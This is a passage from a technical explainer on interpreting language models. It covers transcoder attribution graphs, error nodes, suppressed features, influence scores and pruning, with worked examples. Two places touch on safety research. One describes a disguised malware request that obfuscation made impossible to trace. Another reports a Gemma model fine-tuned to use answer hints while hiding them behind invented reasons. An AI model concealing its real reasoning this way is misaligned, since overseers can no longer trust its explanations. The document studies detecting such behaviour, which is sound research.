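The edges add up to the feature's activation of 1.2, but removing either source reduces the activation to zero, so the two removal effects add up to 2.4. If each unit of activation adds 5 to a logit, the path from B contributes 1 to the logit, but removing B lowers the logit by 6.

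The size of the error depends on how far the pre-activation is above the threshold. Here the margin is 0.1. Lowering B's contribution by 0.05 has exactly the effect the graph predicts, but removing any source with a weight of 0.1 or more drops the feature's activation to zero. An ordinary ReLU has no such jump. With a bias of −1.1 instead of the threshold, the activation would be 0.1, and removing B would lower it by 0.1, less than B's edge weight.

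Some transcoders have no fixed threshold. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, study how image models recognize concepts such as "angry" from icons of fire or upset faces. Their transcoders use a Top-k function, which keeps the 1,024 largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature's activity therefore depends on its competitors as well as its own inputs, but no edge represents this competition. If the function kept only two features and the pre-activations were 5, 3 and 2.9, the third feature would be silent, but it would become active if the second feature's pre-activation fell to 2.8.

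Thresholds also allow features to detect combinations. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate terms for the two numbers, so a feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't form in one step. The model needs intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

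If each number adds 1 to a combination feature with a threshold of 1.5, each edge is 1 and the activation is 2, but the feature activates only when both numbers are present. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved roughly this way on "36+59=". When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the combination features became less active, as did later features for sums ending in 5. The model answered 98 instead of 95.

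There may be no single correct way to divide credit among inputs that produce an output in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole output. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. The paper calls the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

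### Large edges with small effects

Redundant causes lead to the opposite error. In the simplest case, three features each add 4 to the lead of one token's logit over its only rival. Removing one feature reduces the lead from 12 to 8, exactly as the edge predicts. But the token's probability falls only from 99.999% to 99.97%, so the model's answer doesn't visibly change.

Redundancy can also make the prediction for the logit wrong. Suppose two sources each add 5 to a logit, and a capping feature subtracts whatever exceeds 6. The capping feature has an activation of 4, so the logit is 6. Removing one source silences the capping feature and leaves a logit of 5, a fall of 1. The source's direct edge of 5 predicts a fall of 5, and its total of 0 over all paths predicts no change, because the path through the capping feature contributes −5.

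In a third arrangement, a source adds 5 to a logit and suppresses a backup feature that would otherwise add 4.5. The graph shows an edge of 5 and no backup. If we remove the source, the backup becomes active and the logit falls by only 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components may correct for an intervention and weaken its effect. Their local replacement model can reproduce such a response when they perturb it and run it again, since its silent features can become active. The graph contains only the features that were active on the prompt, so it can't show this response.

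Similar features are common in real graphs. On the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. This is one reason researchers group features into supernodes and intervene on the group. Removing one feature may have little effect even when the group is important.

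### Suppressed features have no node

In the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 out of 30 million features are active at a token. Leaving out the inactive features makes the graphs manageable, but it assumes that only active features matter. A feature may be inactive because other features suppressed it, and its inactivity may have determined the model's answer.

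The best-known case concerns questions the model can't answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the name is Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in conversations with the assistant. Features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

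Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0 and receives a default input of 5 and an input of −6 from a known-entity feature. Its pre-activation is −1, so the feature is silent and has no node, and the graph can't include the edge of −6. All the sums remain exact because a silent feature adds nothing to any later node. A graph for "Basketball" could therefore account for the whole logit and still omit the reason the model answered instead of apologizing.

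To find these silent features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and looked for features active on at least one of them. A feature that is active for Batkin and silent for Jordan may have been suppressed on the Jordan prompt. Researchers can add it to the Jordan graph as a target, because its pre-activation is still a linear sum even though its activation is zero. In this case, the edges showed inhibition from the known-entity features. When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. They needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, however, which suggests that the features they had found were only part of the mechanism.

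Comparing prompts works only if the researcher can guess which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that researchers can explore a graph without starting from a hypothesis. As a possible alternative, they suggest looking for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing a single active feature would switch them on. For direct effects in the frozen model, the condition follows from the edge weight. Removing source $s$ activates a silent feature $t$ if

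$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t$$

In the example, removing the contribution of −6 raises the pre-activation to $-1 - (-6) = 5$, which is above the threshold of 0. But if two known-entity features each contributed −6, the pre-activation would be −7, and removing either one would raise it only to −1. A search that removed one feature at a time would miss this case.

The problem also affects attempts to describe connections across many prompts. Many pairs of features have large virtual weights but are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active at the same time. For a source $i$ and a target $j$ with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the weighted connection is

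$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large set of text. If the source always silences the target, the product $a_j a_i$ is always zero, so the most effective inhibitors get a weight of zero.

Some methods omit inhibition even between active features. Ding and colleagues trace only positive edges backward from the output and divide each node's credit among those edges in proportion to their size. If a feature receives inputs of 6, 1 and −4 from three sources, its pre-activation is 3, but their procedure assigns six-sevenths of the credit to the first source, one-seventh to the second and none to the third. Their circuits can therefore show what supported a classification but not what the model had to suppress to reach it.

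### How linear estimates compare with real patching

Researchers had already measured what goes wrong with local slopes in a related method. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass:

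$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation on each prompt, and $L$ is the measure of the output. If the other activation is zero, the estimate is the negative of gradient times input.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using neurons and the parts of attention heads as components. Their prompts included one where the model names the country a city is in and one where it identifies who received a drink. Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any other approximation they tried, but it gave some important components scores near zero, for two reasons.

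Saturated attention was one source of error in the linear estimate. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets 99.75% of the attention. If patching lowers the 6 to 0, that share falls to 50%, a drop of about 0.50. The linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.015, because the slope at the original score is so small. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. On the 12-billion-parameter model and the city prompt, this accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

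The other reason was cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. The correction sets the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the two effects don't cancel in every estimate. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to be specific to certain prompts.

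The combined method, AtP\*, missed fewer important components. Kramár and colleagues judged methods by how well they ranked components and did not measure whether the estimated sizes of the effects were right.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from LRP. Its method, relevance patching, freezes the normalization denominators and, like *ADAG*, uses the ratio of an activation function's output to its input instead of the slope. This can help with saturation. In the exponential example, the slope at $x = 1$ is 0.034, but the ratio is 0.993, which correctly predicts the effect of setting $x$ to 0. For other replacement values, the ratio is only an approximation.

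They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify who receives an object. The two people's roles are swapped between the prompts in each pair. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the real effects for five of the eight models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
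|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did well. RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the results are weak evidence for models of the size that companies now deploy. Correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale, so estimates that were all twice the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

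RelP changes the treatment of both normalization and activation functions, so the comparison does not show which change helped more. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization did not significantly improve attribution patching, which suggests that the activation functions may matter more.

In another experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features, which are closer to the units of attribution graphs. They searched for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects, and compared RelP with integrated gradients, which reduces the saturation problem by averaging gradients, here over ten points. The circuits chosen by the two methods preserved similar shares of the model's performance, and RelP needed only one backward pass.

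None of these correlations measures the accuracy of attribution graphs. Patching swaps in an activation from another prompt, often for a whole layer's output at one position, whereas an edge describes the contribution of a single feature. The graphs also replace the MLPs with transcoders, which add errors. RelP freezes normalization but was run without the LRP rule that freezes attention, so its success is not evidence for freezing attention patterns.

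The types of failure are more likely to carry over. An attribution graph freezes attention patterns, so it attributes nothing to changes in attention, whether or not the attention is saturated. It handles cancellation better because it shows direct edges and indirect paths separately, but effects can still cancel when someone adds up the paths. Its features also have a flat region below their threshold, where the local slope is zero even when a larger change would matter.

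These failures are hard to find by checking a graph's strongest nodes. Kramár and colleagues point out that testing the highest-scoring components one by one exposes those that scored too high but not those that scored too low. They therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed. Removing a silent feature would reveal nothing, because its activation is already zero. Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradient-based estimates to find sparse autoencoder features that would have a large effect if activated. This could show which silent features would have changed the answer, but researchers would still need the edges into those features to learn what kept them silent.

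## Error nodes: the part the features do not explain

Error nodes appear in the graph, often with large edges, but nobody can tell what they represent or what caused them. This differs from the problem with silent features, which can affect the output without appearing in the graph.

### The error vector

At each layer and token position, the error vector is the MLP's true output on the prompt minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it:

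$$e^{\ell}_{c} = y^{\ell}_{c} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{c}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $c$ the position. If the MLP outputs $(3, 1)$ and the transcoder predicts $(2.6, 1.2)$, the error is $(0.4, -0.2)$. This vector passes through the frozen layers like any other. Suppose that tracing back through those layers from one target gives the vector $(5, 0)$ at this point, and tracing back from another gives $(1, 2)$. The error's edge to the first target is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, and its edge to the second is $0.4 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0$, so the same error can affect one feature and not another.

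The error depends on the residual stream, because both the MLP's output and the reconstruction do, so an edge into the error node would make sense in principle. But the MLP's output depends on the stream through its neurons, so the edge would need a linear approximation of the MLP, which transcoders are meant to avoid. The software instead records the error as a fixed vector and treats it as a source, like a token embedding. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Unlike a token embedding, which is a starting point of the model's computation, an error results from earlier steps that the graph leaves out.

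### Where LRP loses relevance

LRP has its own places where part of the score goes missing. One is a unit's bias, which keeps the inputs' shares from adding up unless it gets a share too. The other is the small number $\epsilon$ that some LRP rules add to the denominator:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R(y_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions to unit $j$. Suppose the unit has a score of 8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the contributions are 3 and 1, the inputs receive 5.85 and 1.95, and only 0.2 of the score disappears. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the inputs receive 120 and −116, which add up to 4, so half of the score disappears. Without $\epsilon$ they would receive 240 and −232.

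| | Bias in LRP | Epsilon in LRP | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A constant in the model | A constant in the rule | The transcoder's failure to match the MLP |
| Effect on the sum | Breaks it, unless the bias gets a score | Breaks it | None, because the error counts as a source |
| Remedy | Score the bias | Choose a smaller epsilon | Train a better transcoder |

Error nodes do better than biases and epsilon on completeness, because the sum stays exact, but they are worse for explanation. An error is part of what the model computed from the prompt, and the features do not explain it, whereas a bias has no cause in the prompt and epsilon comes only from the attribution method.

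### How large the errors are

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* defines it for each layer as

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the average MLP output. A transcoder that always predicted the average would score 100%. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar normalized error for their largest transcoders. A recent figure for an open model comes from *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which trains a per-layer transcoder on every layer of Gemma 3 4B-IT.

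| Model | Transcoder | Active features per token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Cross-layer, 10 million features | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer, 30 million features | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, 1.2 million features | 360 | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B-IT | Per-layer, 1.4 million features | 64 in each layer, about 2,200 in all | 4.9% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the models, texts and budgets differ. The Gemma transcoders have the smallest error but use about six times as many active features as the Qwen transcoder, which would make the graph much larger.

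These percentages also make the errors look smaller than they are, because variance is measured in squared lengths. If 27% of the variance is unexplained, the error vector's length is typically about half the MLP output's distance from its average, since $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$.

The unexplained variance differs widely between layers, so an average over layers can mislead. When *Cross-Layer TopK* gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same ten active features, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the layers compete for a shared budget of active features lowered it there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of their models tend to be more abstract. If other models resemble Qwen3-8B, the errors are largest in the layers where a graph would show the intermediate steps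 of the model's reasoning.

Google's open collection *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to study errors in larger models. It includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem how much sparse autoencoders miss and how much this matters in practice.

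Unexplained variance is a poor guide to the second part of that problem. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but unexplained variance rose from 22.6% to 23%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a wider gap between the two measures. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet the predictions were closer to the original model's. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, the comparison favored the neurons, because the linear map was trained to make predictions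 accurate, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the MLP outputs.

### Errors that build up

The replacement model leaves the errors out, so its output shows their combined effect. With an average error of 11.5%, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on 50% of the selected prompts. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because the selection left out the easiest predictions.

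Errors build up because each layer's transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but receives a residual stream that contains the errors from all earlier layers. Suppose each of 17 layers adds a deviation of 1 in the same direction and also enlarges the deviation it receives by 10%. The final deviation is about 40, compared with 17 if the errors only added up. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but feature thresholds can increase the total error, because a small deviation can turn a feature off and remove everything it would have written to later layers.

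The local replacement model adds the recorded error back at every layer, so each transcoder receives the correct input. However, the features do not explain these errors. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input to every node and errors supply the other 20%, a trace that goes back two steps can account for $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the output, and one that goes back four steps for only 41%. Cross-layer transcoders are useful partly because their graphs need fewer steps.

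### Where the trace ends

Errors make some prompts almost impossible to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware that steals passwords, disguised with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused. The graph contained refusal-related features on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what in the request had led to the refusal.

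They consider this unsurprising because the prompt was unlike typical text, so the transcoder was likely to predict the MLP outputs badly. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose, so the graphs may be least informative on some of the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

Ordinary prompts can have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reported in 2025 that in many cases error nodes were too prevalent to trace the important circuits. They did not estimate how often this happens, and published graphs are a poor basis for estimating it because researchers are more likely to publish the graphs they could read.

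Errors also grow when the model has changed since the transcoder was trained. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its choices. It answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint. They then applied cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which were trained on the unmodified model. Reconstruction error changed mostly in layers 20 to 23, which they took to be where the new computation happens.

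Errors are therefore a useful but imprecise warning sign. About a tenth of the total change was specific to the hints, and the method could not separate that part from harmless changes in the format of the answers.

### Holding the error constant

The graph also treats the error as fixed when we ask how changing an earlier feature would affect the output. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to a logit for every unit of an earlier feature's activation, but the transcoder adds only 0.8. When the feature's activation is 10, the MLP adds 10 to the logit, of which the transcoder reproduces 8 and the error node supplies 2. If we turn the feature off, the MLP's contribution falls by 10 in the original model but by only 8 in the local replacement model, because the error node still adds the 2 that depended on the feature.

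The graph can also overestimate the fall. If the transcoder reproduced 1.2 per unit, the error would be −2 and the graph would predict a fall of 12.

In general, the graph ignores the slope of the error, which is the MLP's Jacobian minus the transcoder's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these two Jacobians at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using a transcoder from Gemma Scope 2, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the matrices are proportional. At that similarity, the slope that the graph ignores is at least about 95% as large as the MLP's own slope, however the transcoder's Jacobian is scaled, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$. This comparison overstates the problem for many interventions, because it weights every direction in the residual stream equally, including those in which real text rarely varies.

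### Missing features or a different kind of structure

The earliest evidence about what errors contain comes from sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions and found that the model's predictions changed more than when he substituted random vectors at the same distance from the original, so the errors were not harmless noise. Later that year, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. The rest appeared to contain fewer features that a better autoencoder could learn than the predictable part did. They also found that larger autoencoders produced poor reconstructions on mostly the same text as smaller ones.

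Ameisen and colleagues attribute transcoder errors partly to dictionaries that are too small, since a model may represent far more concepts than a transcoder has features. For example, a large dictionary has room for features that detect rare phrases, which a small one lacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For about 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the best neuron.

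Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but slowly, which suggests that a limited number of features isn't the whole explanation. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the unexplained variance was proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling the dictionary lowered it by about 11%. Halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features if the trend continued, but the researchers fitted the trend over only a fourfold range. Doubling the number of active features lowered the unexplained variance by about 9%. More active features don't always help, though. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, raising the number of active features per layer from 64 to 256 increased the unexplained variance from 4.9% to 5.4%.

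A lower error also doesn't prove that the added features are concepts the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random starting weights on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and counted the features that appeared in both. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, compared with only 22,000 in transcoders with a million features. Most of the matching features closely resembled single neurons of the original MLP.

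Most of the remaining features may be arbitrary ways of fitting the data. But two runs could also find different samples from a very large set of real concepts. Training may also have been too short, since many of the features that didn't resemble neurons had stayed close to their random starting weights.

The other explanation is that MLPs do something that sparse features can't express. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, point out a mismatch in rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map's output can vary. A ReLU MLP acts as a linear map as long as the same neurons stay active, usually one of fairly high rank. A transcoder is also linear as long as the same features stay active, but with 64 active features its rank is at most 64.

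For example, suppose an MLP multiplies its input by 0.1 in a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions, so its rank is 2,560. A transcoder could match the output at any one input if it had a feature that writes the right vector. But when the input changes slightly in all 2,560 directions, 64 active features can reproduce the resulting change in at most 64 of them. A larger dictionary doesn't raise this limit, because only active features contribute to the output.

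Paulo and colleagues therefore added a skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP's input directly to its output, so that the features only have to reproduce the rest. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, patching in an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for one with a skip connection. The features were no harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections also lowered the unexplained variance of both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. These results are good evidence that part of the error is structure that sparse features represent poorly. They don't show how much of the remaining error is of this kind, and McDougall and colleagues still list the search for "truly nonlinear features" among the open problems.

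Skip connections improve attribution graphs less than the lower error suggests. Suppose the residual stream entering a layer contains 6 from features and 4 from earlier errors, and the skip connection multiplies it by 0.5. The connection then adds 3 that can be traced to features and 2 that can be traced to error nodes. The layer's own error shrinks, but some of what replaces it is error from earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this is why skip connections usually failed to increase the share of the output that GPT-2 graphs could trace to the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave a net advantage.

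## Influence scores and pruning thresholds

The replacement score measures how much of an output a graph traces to the prompt rather than to error nodes. It depends on influence, an unsigned score for how much one node affects another over all the paths between them. Software also uses influence to select which nodes and edges to show. Unlike signed path sums, influence doesn't add up to the logit, so a graph can have a high replacement score even when errors supply nearly all of the output.

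### From edge weights to influence

A small graph is enough to show the calculation. It has one token embedding E, two features F1 and F2, two error nodes R1 and R2, and one output:

| Target | From E | From R1 | From F1 | From F2 | From R2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 | 1 | – | – | – | 5 |
| F2 | 3 | −1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. The edges into the output have absolute values of 6, 3 and 1, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The edges into F1 become 0.8 from E and 0.2 from R1, and those into F2 become 0.75 and 0.25. These numbers fill a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.

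Each entry of $A$ is the strength of a path with one edge. The strength of a longer path is the product of its edges. The matrix $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ is the sum over all lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends because edges only run forward, so there is a longest path. The expression on the right gives the same total without listing any paths, because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ leaves only $I$.

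In the example, E reaches the output through F1 with strength $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ and through F2 with strength $0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.225$, so its influence is 0.705. The output's full row in $B$ is:

| Node | E | F1 | F2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the output | 0.705 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.1 |

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backward from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk picks an incoming edge with probability equal to its normalized weight. Every walk ends at an embedding or an error node, so the influences of E, R1 and R2 add up to 1.

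If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is the average of its entries in the output nodes' rows, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. For example, if there are two output tokens with probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a node has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second, its average influence is $(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.37$. The library from Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most probable tokens as output nodes, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

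The pseudocode in Ameisen and colleagues' paper doesn't match their description of this step. It multiplies $B$ by the output weights on the right, which gives the outputs' influence on each node. That influence is always zero because no edges leave the outputs. Averaging the rows, as the text describes, requires the weights to be on the left.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

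The replacement score is the influence of the embeddings divided by the combined influence of embeddings and errors. In the example it is $0.705/(0.705 + 0.295) = 0.705$. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from embeddings to outputs through features rather than error nodes. No edge enters an error node, so a path from an embedding can't pass through one. The score therefore compares paths that start at embeddings with paths that start at errors.

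The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's normalized input that comes from features or embeddings, then averages these shares over the graph, weighting each node by its influence. The shares are 0.9 for the output, 0.8 for F1 and 0.75 for F2. If the output has a weight of 1, the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.84$$

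The verbal definition can be read in more than one way. Leaving out the output node would lower the score to 0.78. Counting embeddings and error nodes as fully explained, because no error feeds into them, would raise it to 0.90. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs make the same choices.

Ameisen and colleagues write that the completeness score gives more "partial credit", whereas the replacement score rewards complete explanations. In their two graphs for the patent-office text, the completeness scores are nearly equal, at 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37, respectively.

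Path length probably explains most of this gap. A backward walk reaches the prompt only if it avoids the error nodes at every step, so small losses multiply. On another prompt, a capital-city analogy, the average path from an embedding to the output had 2.3 edges with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. If the probability of avoiding the errors at each step equals the completeness score, the chance of reaching the prompt is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs. These values are close to the published scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The CLT would then score higher here mainly because its paths are shorter, since its errors at each step are only slightly smaller.

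The CLT shortens paths by merging repeated features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. Across the test prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the two scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

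### What discarding the signs hides

Signed path sums give a very different figure for the prompt's share of the output than the roughly 70% that a replacement score of 0.705 seems to imply. F1 has an activation of 5 and adds 6 to the output, so each unit of activation adds 1.2. F2 has an activation of 2 and subtracts 3, so each unit subtracts 1.5.

| Source | Influence | Through F1 | Through F2 | Direct | Signed total |
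|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.705 | 4.8 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| R1 | 0.195 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
| R2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

E supplies only 0.3 of the output's 4, and the errors supply the other 3.7. The score can also be too low. If a feature fed only by the prompt adds 4 to a logit and two errors add 2 and −2, the errors cancel and the prompt supplies the whole total, but the replacement score is 0.5.

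Ignoring signs when ranking nodes prevents positive and negative influences from cancelling. By signed total, E would be the least important source in the example, even though both features get most of their input from it. A researcher who removed E from the graph couldn't tell what activated them. Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in attribution patching, where it hid important components.

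Unsigned scores are also more stable. If the edge from E to F1 were 4.4 instead of 4, E's signed total would more than double, from 0.3 to 0.78, while the replacement score would rise only from 0.705 to 0.719. Unsigned scores also stay between 0 and 1, whereas signed shares can become very large when the total is close to zero.

This stability can hide large effects. Suppose a feature receives 100 from one source and −99 from another, so its activation is 1. It contributes 1 of a logit's total of 10, and other features contribute the rest. The feature's influence is 0.1, and each source gets only about 0.05. But removing the negative source would raise the feature's activation to 100 and the logit to 109. Normalizing the inputs discards their absolute size, so two large opposing inputs can get the same influence scores as two small ones.

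Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, this gives a similar replacement score, 0.69, but F2 has no influence because its only edge to the output is negative. Any feature that acts only by suppressing the answer would disappear from the pruned graph. Absolute values at least keep strong inhibitors in the ranking, and the software still displays the signs of the edges that survive pruning.

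Ameisen and colleagues found that, despite these faults, influence predicts the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges or activations do. It is less suited to explaining why a model chose one answer over another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. It measured the share of the flow from inputs to outputs that passed through features for the planned word. The share was higher when the models correctly chose "an" than when they failed to, but it was never large. According to the paper, this is probably because much of the flow passes through features that promote articles in general, whether "a" or "an".

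One remedy is to build the graph for the difference between two logits, an option Hanna and colleagues provide. In a graph for the "an" logit minus the "a" logit, a feature that adds 3 to both has a direct edge of 0, while a feature that adds 3 to "an" and 1 to "a" has an edge of 2. The influence scores then describe the choice between the two words, not the support they share.

### How pruning works

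The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes first and then edges. It ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then recomputes influence on the remaining graph and scores each edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score. These defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The researchers call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and set the values by hand to preserve important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

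A node threshold of 0.8 applies to the nodes' share of total influence, not to the share of the logit they explain. A path adds to the influence of every node on it, so the influences in the example total 1.9. E has 37% of this total, F1 has 32% and F2 has 16%. The printed pseudocode keeps nodes while the running total of these shares is at most 80%, so it keeps E and F1, which together have 69%, and drops F2, which would bring the running total to 84%.

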